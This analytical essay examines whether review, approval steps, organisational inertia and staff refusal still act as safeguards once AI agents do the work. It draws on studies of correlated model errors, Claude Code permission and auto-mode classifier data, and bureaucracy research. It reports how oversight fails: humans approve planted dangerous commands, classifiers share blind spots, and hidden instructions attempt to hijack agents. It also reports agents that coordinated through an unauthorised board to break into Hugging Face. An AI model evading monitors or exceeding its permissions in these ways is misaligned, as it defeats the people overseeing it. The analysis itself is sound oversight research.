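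Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 language models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, with up to ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues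 knew of no public link between the two.

The rate at which bad work passes review depends on both these figures and how often the reviewer is wrong on the questions that the first model misses. If a reviewing model answers each question itself and approves the first model's answer when the two match, a wrong answer passes only when the reviewer chooses the same wrong option. A reviewer that is wrong on half of the questions the first model misses would approve 30 per cent of the wrong answers if the two models agree 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong. With random errors, it would approve 17 per cent. The half is illustrative, and somebody would have to measure the actual share for a real pair of models.

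When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself. Similarly, in Liu's simulations, discussion among agents prone to the same errors often worsened the results.

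The models that Kim and colleagues tested are at least eighteen months old, and an exam question is much simpler than a benefit claim or a change to a large program. A software reviewer can also run the code, which gives it evidence independent of its own judgement. But errors were more alike among the more accurate models, so there is little reason to expect better models alone to solve the problem.

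Organisations can make reviewers more independent by giving them different information. The classifier in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve a dangerous command, and found that the classifier did worse when it could read them. An agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy will describe it as a test copy, and a reviewer who relies on that description will repeat the mistake. With this restriction, however, the classifier cannot always tell whether the agent looked up a file's name or made it up.

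### What approval boards achieve

The evidence on how well human approval steps work is not encouraging. Many large firms require a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists, to approve each change to their live software. In 2021 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, reviewed about a million such changes. It found that the boards had approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and that firms that released changes frequently had done better than those that released them rarely.

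DORA's 2019 research found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure once they are live. External approval was associated with slower delivery. DORA's explanation is that a slow process leads teams to release changes in larger batches, which are riskier. Suppose a team holds back twenty changes for a monthly meeting and releases them together. If something breaks, the engineers have to consider twenty changes and 190 pairs of changes that might have interfered with each other. Had they released the changes one by one, they would have checked the latest one first. In this case the approval step lengthens the response time because it makes the cause of a fault harder to find.

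DORA also observes that board members may be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. It advises teams to have a colleague review each change during development and to use automated tests to find faults early.

Neither finding shows that the boards were useless, because an approval rate means little without knowing how many of the proposals were bad. If 5 per cent are bad, a perfect board approves 95 per cent of proposals, the reviewer in the worked example approves 86.5 per cent, and a board that never reads anything approves them all. A rate above 90 per cent could therefore come from either excellent or very poor review.

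The comparison between firms has a different weakness. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. Firms with fragile systems may therefore have both more approval boards and more failures, which could hide a benefit from the boards.

A board may also prevent harm without refusing anything. An engineer who expects awkward questions may run another test or decide that a risky change isn't worth defending. An approval rate doesn't measure this effect. DORA's failure rate would show better preparation, but not a drop in the number of changes. If the prospect of a meeting discourages half of all changes, good and bad alike, the firm has half as many failures at the same failure rate. It also loses good changes, including some that would have repaired faults.

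This deterrence probably would not survive if agents submitted the work. The engineer is cautious partly because they have to face colleagues, and writing up a proposal takes time, which an agent has plenty of. Developers can instruct or train an agent to test its work before submitting it, but then the instruction or training provides the protection and the prospect of a meeting adds nothing.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

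Even a good reviewer needs time. Suppose that one person can review ten items a day on average, that items arrive at random, and that some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time between an item's arrival and the decision on it is

1 / (*c* − *a*) days,

where *c* is the number of items the reviewer can handle in a day and *a* is the number that arrive. With eight arrivals a day, an item takes half a day. With 9.5, it takes two days, so a 19 per cent increase in work quadruples the delay. With twelve, the reviewer falls behind by two more items every day and the delay grows without limit.

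If the organisation lets work wait for review, the review stays as good as it was, and only ten items a day take effect however quickly the agents produce them. A human approval step can therefore preserve the slow pace of the old routine after agents have taken over every earlier step. This is expensive because the organisation is paying for agents whose output sits in a queue.

The alternative is for reviewers to look less closely. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example gives ten items a day full attention and approves the rest unread. The share of bad items that pass then rises from a fifth to a third at twelve arrivals a day, to 60 per cent at twenty, and to 92 per cent at a hundred. Every file is still signed, so nobody who looks only at the records would notice the difference.

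Software development is the best place to look for these effects, because AI has greatly increased the amount of code submitted for review. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* describes how an author can quickly generate a very large change that a colleague then has to check line by line, so the time AI saves the author becomes extra work for the reviewer.

DORA's annual surveys suggest that organisations at first let work wait and later let more of it through. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, the 2024 survey found that each 25 per cent increase in an organisation's use of AI was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability. In 2025, with about 5,000 respondents, more use of AI was associated with higher throughput but still more instability. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as better throughput, often with a loss of stability.

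But DORA changed how it measured between the two surveys and did not record how closely people reviewed. It also suggests other reasons for the higher throughput, such as AI handling the routine parts of writing code and leaving developers more time to release it. Overloaded reviewers could have caused the instability, but the surveys don't establish that they did.

Records from development tools show the queue more directly. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers over about two years and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The median time a change spent in review rose by 441 per cent, while the number of changes each developer merged into the shared code rose by only 16 per cent. When a queue is close to capacity, a small rise in work can cause a delay like this. The average change was also 51 per cent larger,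 so it probably took longer to check.

Reviewers in Faros' data appear to have responded in both of the ways the model allows. Work waited longer, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31 per cent. AI agents reviewed a quarter of all changes, up from none in Faros' previous data, although agents working on their own initiative submitted fewer than one in a hundred. In these organisations, AI was taking over review faster than it was taking over the whole job of writing changes.

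Faros also reports that incidents, meaning failures in live systems, rose by 243 per cent per merged change, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If each developer merged 16 per cent more changes and each change caused 3.4 times as many incidents, monthly incidents should have roughly quadrupled unless the number of developers fell sharply, but Faros found that they rose by 58 per cent. The measures may come from different groups of teams, or a few teams with extreme ratios may have raised the average. Incidents probably increased, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

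Faros sells software for monitoring engineering work, and it published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use. It had no comparison group of teams that did not adopt AI, so other changes over the same two years could account for part of the increase. It also did not adjust incidents for the size of changes. Faros concludes that adding reviewers would treat a symptom and that companies should improve the code before anyone submits it. In terms of the filter, that means reducing the number of bad items that arrive rather than making the chain stricter.

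There is some evidence that teams can adapt. CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, tracks how often these succeed on a project's main branch, the shared version from which teams release. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported a success rate of 70.8 per cent, the lowest in more than five years, and a typical repair time of 72 minutes after a failure. By July the rate had risen to 76.7 per cent, though CircleCI noted that this was still well below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reported further improvement in both success rates and repair times, based on 22 million automated runs from August.

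The queue was still there. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, activity on feature branches, where developers prepare changes before merging them, rose by 40 per cent, and activity on main branches by 17 per cent. The typical main branch still had about 1.7 runs a day. Developers were starting much more work than they were finishing, and Confident Commit suggests that organisations were using their new capacity to take on more projects.

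CircleCI's recovery counts against the idea that more AI-written code must lead to ever more failures. It is weaker evidence on whether human review improved, because a successful run means only that the code passed the tests somebody had written. CircleCI also sells the kind of automated checking that its reports recommend. It cites a small group of very fast teams as evidence that some organisations have solved the problem. But Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, found that in the earlier data this group's automated runs averaged six seconds, which is hardly enough time to build and test a substantial program.

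Some companies are relying less on approval and more on recovery. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls after AI more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month. The company changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to reverse a faulty release, though reversal helps only with mistakes that it can undo.

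### Approval without scrutiny

People who supervise coding agents face the same problem much more often, because an agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon and almost every request is harmless. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's data.

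Many users have stopped receiving approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. According to the report in 华尔街见闻, by June 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

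Anthropic concludes that people still oversee the agent as they gain experience, but move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. However, people who reach 750 sessions probably trusted it most to begin with, so the figures may partly reflect who keeps using the tool rather than what people learn.

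Watching agents and interrupting them when necessary is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. But this method relies on a person reacting quickly instead of approving each action beforehand, and a quick reaction does not help against a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

As with the approval boards, a 97 per cent acceptance rate does not prove that people aren't reading the requests, because most of them deserve approval. Testing this requires submitting a request that is known to be bad. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid software developers. Partway through a coding session, the company running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the developer approved it. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is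 now the default in Claude Code* that only 13.6 per cent refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The developers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change. This is strong evidence that frequent requests wear down a reviewer's attention, even when each takes only seconds to read.

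It is weaker evidence about how people behave when they have something to lose. The developers worked in a test environment on systems that did not belong to them, and an owner asked to approve deleting live customer data would presumably take more care. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. It did compare real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those in which people approved the commands, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action that the user had not clearly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

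The test with planted commands also gives a rare measurement of how often people and an AI reviewer make the same mistakes. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The developers refused 13.6 per cent of commands overall, but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5 per cent. If both had to approve each command, the share stopped would rise from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. It would have risen to 90.5 per cent if their mistakes had been unrelated. Their mistakes probably overlap because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the classifier. An inattentive person would therefore stop very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier misses.

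Since August, the default on most of Anthropic's plans has been auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes as a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. This is probably an improvement for people who were approving requests without reading them. But Anthropic warned in March that this classifier was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

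Deliberate attacks are harder to assess. An outside firm made 720 attempts to hijack three of Anthropic's models in auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, when the download is a program that steals data. Each command would look routine, and a human reviewer could easily approve it too. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, so that less depends on anyone's approval.

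People seem to pay attention when a request is worth reading. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and according to 华尔街见闻 users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of these rejections are probably because users prefer a different design rather than because they are worried about safety, but users have to read at least part of a plan to reject it for either reason. An organisation that can manage ten careful reviews a day would probably do better to use them on plans and irreversible actions than on every command an agent wants to run.

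## How fast a change of practice takes hold

Reviewers check claims against the rules, so if head office issues a bad rule, even a careful reviewer will approve the claims that follow it. The harm then depends on how many people apply the rule before someone withdraws it. Clerks have to hear about a new rule, attend a training day and give up an old habit, and some never do. This resistance to changing a routine is inertia in the strict sense.

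### One instruction for every case

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 clerks and can retrain 50 of them a week, so the last group adopts a new rule in the twentieth week. If the rule is wrong and the agency withdraws it after six weeks, the clerks will have applied it for a combined 50 + 100 + 150 + 200 + 250 + 300 = 1,050 working weeks. An agency that uses AI agents can edit one instruction or replace one model, and every case follows the new rule from the first day. Over the same six weeks, the agents would do as much faulty work as clerks would in 6,000 working weeks.

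Slow retraining also delays corrections. If the old rule was the faulty one, clerks awaiting training apply it for another 9,500 clerk-weeks, whereas editing an AI agent's instructions ends the error at once. Slow uptake therefore saves 4,950 clerk-weeks of error when the new rule is bad and adds 9,500 when it is good. If both kinds of error do equal harm, slowness helps only when at least about two-thirds of new rules are bad. An agency that takes longer to withdraw bad rules gains more from slow uptake, but at least half of its new rules would still have to be bad for slowness to help. Few agencies can have that many bad rules. Resistance to change is therefore a poor safeguard on average, and the better argument for it concerns rare, very large errors.

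Suppose that each of the 1,000 clerks handles one affected claim a day and has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a new rule, independently of the others. On average 20 claims a day go wrong, and the chance that more than 40 do is about one in 50,000. If a single model handles all 1,000 claims, with the same 2 per cent chance of misreading the rule, it applies the same reading to every claim. The average is still 20, but there is now a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 claims go wrong, and otherwise none do.

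Over fifty new rules, the model has a 64 per cent chance of completely misreading at least one. The clerks will almost certainly make some mistakes with every rule, but they will never all misread the same one unless the rule is misleading. Many errors arriving at once matters if harm grows faster than the number of errors. An appeals office that can hear 50 cases a day can handle 20 wrong decisions, but it would need four weeks to hear the cases from one day of the faulty model's output.

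The model's error is also much easier to find. An auditor who reads ten of the clerks' files has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a misreading, but would see the model's error in the first file. The agency can then correct one instruction instead of tracking down 20 clerks. A model that changes every case at once is therefore most dangerous when nobody checks its early results. Actual models fall somewhere between these extremes, since a model may misread a rule only when a claimant words something in a certain way. Using several models would help less than if their errors were independent, because different models tend to share errors, which is also why reviewers running on different models often miss the same things.

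### What slow learners contribute

Staff who keep to an old practice are sometimes right. March (1991) used a simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* to show how an organisation can benefit from such staff.

Reality in the simulation consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Each of 50 people holds a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). Their first beliefs are random, so the average person starts out right about ten facts, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organisation also has a set of beliefs, which March called its code. The code represents the organisation's rules, procedures and norms, and starts at 0 for every fact.

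In each period, people learn from the code. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's own, that person adopts it with probability *p*₁. The code also changes, drawing on those people whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, it switches to their view with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*,

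where *k* is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If *p*₂ is 0.5, and five people disagree while two agree, *k* is 3 and the code switches with a probability of 87.5 per cent.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly. People learn only from the code, and the code changes only in response to people, so eventually everyone's beliefs match the code. Learning then stops, even if those beliefs are false. March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning rates and measured how much the organisation knew when learning stopped. When people learned quickly from the code, they reached agreement sooner but knew less. The organisation learned most when people adopted the code slowly and the code was updated quickly to match the views of the best informed. People who conform at once give up their correct beliefs along with their false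 ones, before the correct ones can enter the code.

March combined slow learners, with a *p*₁ of 0.1, and fast learners, with a *p*₁ of 0.9. The mixed group ended up knowing more than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average rate. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed a disproportionate share of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most from it. Individuals therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, and an organisation that leaves the choice to its staff may end up with too few slow learners.

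March also gave each fact about reality a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every period. With a fixed staff, the code became more accurate at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because people who all agreed had nothing left to learn from one another. This decline did not happen when each person had a 10 per cent chance of leaving in every period and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them disagreed with the code where it had become wrong.

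In the benefit office, a slow learner might be a clerk who keeps deducting childcare costs from income after new guidance omits the deduction. If few of this clerk's decisions are overturned on appeal, head office may look at the files, see why, and restore the deduction. A thousand copies of one model with the same instruction are like a staff with a *p*₁ of 1 and no newcomers. No copy keeps the old practice, so head office has no decisions made the old way to compare with the new ones.

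The simulation leaves out the hardest part, which is identifying the people who know more than the code. The code always draws on them, whereas a real office needs appeals, audits or other evidence to find them. Without such evidence, the slow learners only make the office inconsistent, and two families with the same income receive different amounts. March also measured what the organisation knew in the end, not how many mistakes its members made along the way.

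Agents don't all have to work the same way. A manager could give five versions of an instruction to five groups of agents, compare the results on similar claims, and learn more in a week than head office would from years of clerks keeping to their own methods. But somebody has to think of doing this and accept that some versions will be worse, whereas people vary in how they work without anyone planning it.

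Inertia may also help by altering the order in which changes take effect. Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, modelled an organisation as a set of routines that depend on one another. In their model, this reordering can lead the organisation to useful variations. Suppose the benefit office decides to collect payslips online and drop the second signature. If the checkers are slow to give up signing, the office works for some months with online payslips and two signatures, and may find this better than both the old system and the plan. Agents that adopt both changes overnight never try that combination. This is only a possible mechanism, and the model cannot establish how often real organisations benefit from it.

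### Whether reorganising is dangerous

In Hannan and Freeman's theory, selection favours organisations that reproduce their structure reliably, so changing an organisation's core should make it more likely to fail. Researchers have tested this on whole industries, with conflicting results.

In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991), Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. In October 1978 the US government stopped controlling fares and entry to the industry, which gave airlines a strong reason to rethink their business. The researchers recorded when an airline began or stopped carrying more than one product, such as passengers and freight, and when it entered or sold other businesses. They found that the number of these changes an airline had made had no significant effect on its risk of closing or being taken over.

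Other results also fit the theory poorly. Kelly and Amburgey had expected deregulation to prompt more changes of strategy, but airlines became less likely to diversify or sell off businesses. Older airlines, however, were less likely to make some of the changes, as the theory predicts. Airlines also tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before, which Kelly and Amburgey called momentum. An organisation with momentum may look adaptable when it is only repeating familiar kinds of change.

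The lack of an observed effect on failure is weak evidence that reorganising is safe. The study recorded only 89 changes and 62 failures among the airlines, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk. It also left out some of the largest reforms of the period, such as the move from direct routes to hub networks. Earlier studies that Kelly and Amburgey review were just as inconclusive. Two of four core changes raised the risk of failure among voluntary organisations, as did three of eight among savings and loan associations in California.

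Evidence from the car industry supports the theory. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll studied American car makers from 1885 to 1981 and found that the process of changing an organisation's core raised its risk of failure. They separate this disruption from the value of the firm's new position, since a car maker can choose a better market and still go bankrupt during the move. According to Dobrev and colleagues, most studies have found that core changes increase the risk, but researchers disagree about what belongs to the core. One study classed replacing a chief executive as a peripheral change, while another classed replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as a core one.

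The conflicting results may also come from a statistical problem. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, point out that successful firms expand their premises and failing firms replace their leaders. A simple comparison may therefore credit the expansion with success that the firm already had, or blame the new leader for a decline that began earlier. Beck and colleagues instead compared each firm with itself before and after a change, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, and got very different results. This method works for outcomes that researchers can measure every year, such as growth, but it cannot show whether reorganising causes firms to fail, because a firm fails only once.

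Beck and colleagues doubt that change builds momentum, for a similar reason. Some firms change more often than others, so firms that have already changed three times are mostly ones that were always likely to change again. Zimmermann's *Dynamics of Organizational Adaptation, Inertia, and Routines* describes their later finding that organisations became less likely to change again with each change they made, perhaps because each one left less to fix.

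If reorganising is dangerous, slowness may be part of the reason. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll developed a formal theory in which a change in one unit forces changes in others. When the benefit office moves payslips online, for example, its post room, training team and appeals staff all have to adjust. Until they do, parts of the organisation follow incompatible rules, and it misses opportunities while it resolves the conflicts. In their theory, the expected harm increases with the number and complexity of the links between units, and with the time a typical unit takes to respond.

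Agents could reduce this harm considerably. If a change forces six units to adjust and each takes eight weeks, the organisation spends 48 unit-weeks reorganising. If agents cut this to one week per unit, it spends six. But managers may also reorganise more often when it takes less time, and if they do so eight times as often, the total time spent reorganising is the same as before. All this work, like Hannan and Freeman's original theory, concerns the organisation's own survival rather than harm to its clients.

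### Why agents may resist change

Changing a practice by editing one instruction is easy only if that instruction controls the work. Clerks often adjust a routine without being told to, whereas conventional software stays the same until somebody edits it. An agent can read a new law for itself, but what it does also depends on its tools, its permissions and the records its designers have given it.

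Past decisions are an especially likely source of inertia. Suppose an agency's AI agent looks up earlier claims as examples, and its store holds 10,000 decisions made under a faulty rule. The agency corrects the rule and adds 500 new decisions a week. Ten weeks later, two-thirds of the examples still follow the old rule, and if the agent copies some of them, its own mistakes are added to the store. Unlike a clerk's habits, which end when the clerk retires, the old decisions stay until somebody removes them. Liu warns that agents may treat compressed summaries as authoritative and that a shared memory can make an error permanent.

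The problem grows when several agents share the work, for example with one each to plan, decide, review and keep records. If the agency gives the new rule to the deciding agent but not to the reviewing agent, the reviewer will reject correct decisions. Liu found that handovers between agents can also lose details. If each handover preserves 95 per cent of the relevant details, five handovers preserve only about 77 per cent, and the exception that justified a decision may be among those lost. An organisation made up of agents can therefore be slow to change even with no human employees to resist.

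Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, distinguish the technical difficulty of a task from the difficulty of doing it within an organisation. After a merger, a personnel officer may have to work out when some employees' service began. The calculation is trivial, but the officer has to reconcile a handbook, a merger agreement and a benefits administrator's records, some of them confidential or contradictory. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent tests of AI systems and found that only 118, or 23 per cent, claimed to cover any of the organisational conditions in their classification, such as distributed information or divided authority. Almost none covered work with colleagues. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent can carry a change through a real organisation.

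Barres and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents that lose details in a chain of handovers may still coordinate well when they can all read the same board, so it would be unwise to rely on poor coordination as a safeguard.

People may also lose the ability to take the work back. If the agency stops hiring clerks and 15 per cent of the remaining clerks leave each year, 444 of the original 1,000 will still be there after five years. Few of them will have decided a claim in that time. If the agents now handle five times as many claims as the clerks once did, even the full 1,000 could not keep up. Managers who find a serious fault would then have to choose between leaving the agents running and stopping payments.

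The agency could avoid this by having some clerks decide a sample of claims every week. This would keep their skills in use and, because the clerks might disagree with the agents, restore some of the variety in March's simulation. But it would cost money and look wasteful while the agents do well. Without something like this, handing work to agents may make individual rules easier to change but the decision to use agents much harder to reverse.

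### How quickly organisations adopt AI

All this matters only once agents have taken over the work, which inertia may also delay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate an argument from their earlier essay, "AI as Normal Technology", that AI capabilities come to affect society in four stages. Developers improve what models can do, companies build products around them, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. A better model does not remove the obstacles at the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of failing to modernise are plain.

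On this view, an agency cannot replace its clerks with AI agents until it has changed its contracts, its computer systems and perhaps the law, and its old routines slow each of these changes. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which draw on the same work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down, so the rapid advances of 2026 don't refute it. Testing it requires evidence of what organisations have done with AI.

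Official American statistics give it some support. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Use did not change significantly among firms with fewer than 20 employees. The rate was about 40 per cent in the information sector and about 14 per cent in retail. Firms' plans were modest too, with 20 to 23 per cent expecting to use AI within six months. Such plans have been fairly reliable. Early in 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

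The growth rate is less reassuring. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. At that pace, starting from 18 per cent, about half of firms would be using AI within two years and 85 per cent within three. Growth may have slowed since, but a rise from 17 to 19.8 per cent between mid-December and early May would still be equivalent to about 49 per cent a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

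A count of firms gives a one-person shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 per cent. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50 to 60 per cent. Large organisations, which have the most elaborate routines and handle the most cases, are therefore adopting AI sooner than the national average suggests.

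Most of this use is still limited. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three business functions or fewer, and 66 per cent used it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. Only 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly than the overall adoption rate does, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department summarises documents with a chatbot. The surveys don't show what share of firms have handed a whole routine to agents, but it is probably much smaller than 18 per cent.

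Employees can also start using AI without waiting for their employer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers in 23 per cent of firms used AI for their tasks, including in some firms that had not adopted it themselves. Allen cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Inertia evidently does little to stop a clerk from asking a chatbot for help. It is a greater obstacle to an agent that decides claims, because a clerk usually cannot authorise an agent to pay money from the agency's account.

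A slow national trend can also hide very fast changes inside particular organisations. Zimmermann describes how the New York Stock Exchange kept to manual trading for decades while its rivals automated. Large customers wanted faster trades, but the exchange's managers gave more attention to the firms that traded on the floor, which owned the exchange. Then, between 2006 and 2007, the exchange went from mainly manual to almost entirely electronic trading, and greatly reduced the number of traders and the space they worked in. Zimmermann argues that a long period without change strengthens an organisation's commitment to its existing practices, but that once change begins, the commitment weakens and each step makes the next one easier. Inertia delayed the exchange's automation for decades but did not make it gradual, so within about a year of the change starting, a fault in the new system would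 have affected nearly all of the exchange's trading.

Once an organisation has installed agents, later changes can reach it much faster. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, for example, its customers did not have to retrain anyone for the new practice to take hold. An agency that spent five years preparing to use agents may receive its supplier's next model in a day. It can often keep the old model while it tests the new one, but suppliers eventually withdraw old models, and the agency then has to switch.

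## People who refuse, question or delay

A new instruction takes effect immediately only if everyone who has to carry it out cooperates. A manager who wants the benefit office to reject every claim with a missing payslip needs clerks to write the letters, checkers to sign them and someone to take calls from claimants. Any of these people can refuse, ask for the order in writing or let the files pile up.

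### How staff soften or stop an order

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of this power in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Their superiors cannot watch most of what they do, and their cases vary too much for rules to settle every one, so they decide a great deal for themselves. Lipsky argued that these decisions add up to the policy the public actually receives. A clerk who thinks the payslip order is harsh can ring claimants before the deadline and tell them what is missing, so that fewer people lose their money even though the order still applies.

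Lipsky did not think workers used this discretion mainly to protect people. Workers have too many cases and too little time, so they take shortcuts, such as favouring the easiest clients. The clerk may, for example, ring polite claimants about the deadline but let rude ones miss it.

Staff who object more strongly can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit hurts an employer only if the person who leaves is hard to replace, and an employer is more likely to heed a complaint from somebody who could leave. But exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the quality of the work are often the first to go. If the three clerks most troubled by the payslip order resign, the office loses the people most likely to argue against it.

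In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, describes career civil servants who stay in their jobs and quietly work against their superiors' wishes. They carry out orders slowly, leak documents or pass information to outside groups. O'Leary calls this guerrilla government. She does not treat everyone who practises it as a hero, since an official with poor judgement can use the same tactics.

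Open refusal also depends on how many colleagues are refusing. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of collective behaviour that applies well to an office, though his main example was riots. Suppose 100 clerks are given an order. One will refuse whatever the others do, another will refuse once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, up to one who will refuse only after the other 99 have. The first refusal sets off all the rest, and the order fails.

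If an AI agent that always complies replaces the clerk who was waiting for one refusal, the boldest clerk still refuses, but the other 98 carry on working because each is waiting for at least two refusals. Automating one job has cut the number of refusals from 100 to one. This is an extreme case, and real clerks' thresholds are not spaced so evenly, but it is a reason to doubt that an office that automates half its jobs keeps half its protection.

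### A coup that failed and a fraud that did not

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. Large crowds gathered around the Russian parliament in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition. The plotters prepared to storm the building. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit due to lead the assault, balked at the number of people they would have to kill, and some army commanders held back their troops. The assault never took place, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

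It is hard to say how much of this was due to refusal. Much of the testimony comes from officers who later had good reason to stress their defiance, and the plotters were also hesitant. But the plotters had no other way to take the building, so the reluctance of a fairly small number of people was enough to matter.

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo mostly complied. In a 2020 settlement with the US Justice Department, the bank paid $3 billion and admitted that between 2002 and 2016 its unrealistic sales targets had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without customers' consent or under false pretences. Staff who were afraid of missing their targets found ways to meet them, so no manager had to order anyone to forge a signature.

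Some Wells Fargo employees objected. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who had lost their job after reporting suspected fraud to superiors and to the bank's ethics line. Others left, and the bank hired replacements. It also dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice but kept the sales targets until the scandal became public. Like the in-house lawyers who warned about Robodebt, the objectors could complain but not stop the work.

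The Alpha officers could see the crowd and would have had to act together. Each bank employee handled one account at a time, did a little harm each time, and could lose their job for refusing. Most office work is more like the bank's than the coup, which suggests that refusal is a weak safeguard against gradual, dispersed harm. Known cases may understate its value, however, because a bad plan that a manager drops after two awkward conversations rarely leaves a record, while a fraud that continues for fourteen years ends up in court.

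The same power can block policies that are lawful and good. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Kim Davis, the elected clerk of Rowan County in Kentucky, objected on religious grounds and stopped issuing marriage licences. In September a federal judge jailed her for contempt of court, and her deputies began issuing the licences. If everyone in the office had agreed with Davis, it would have been much harder to get the licences issued.

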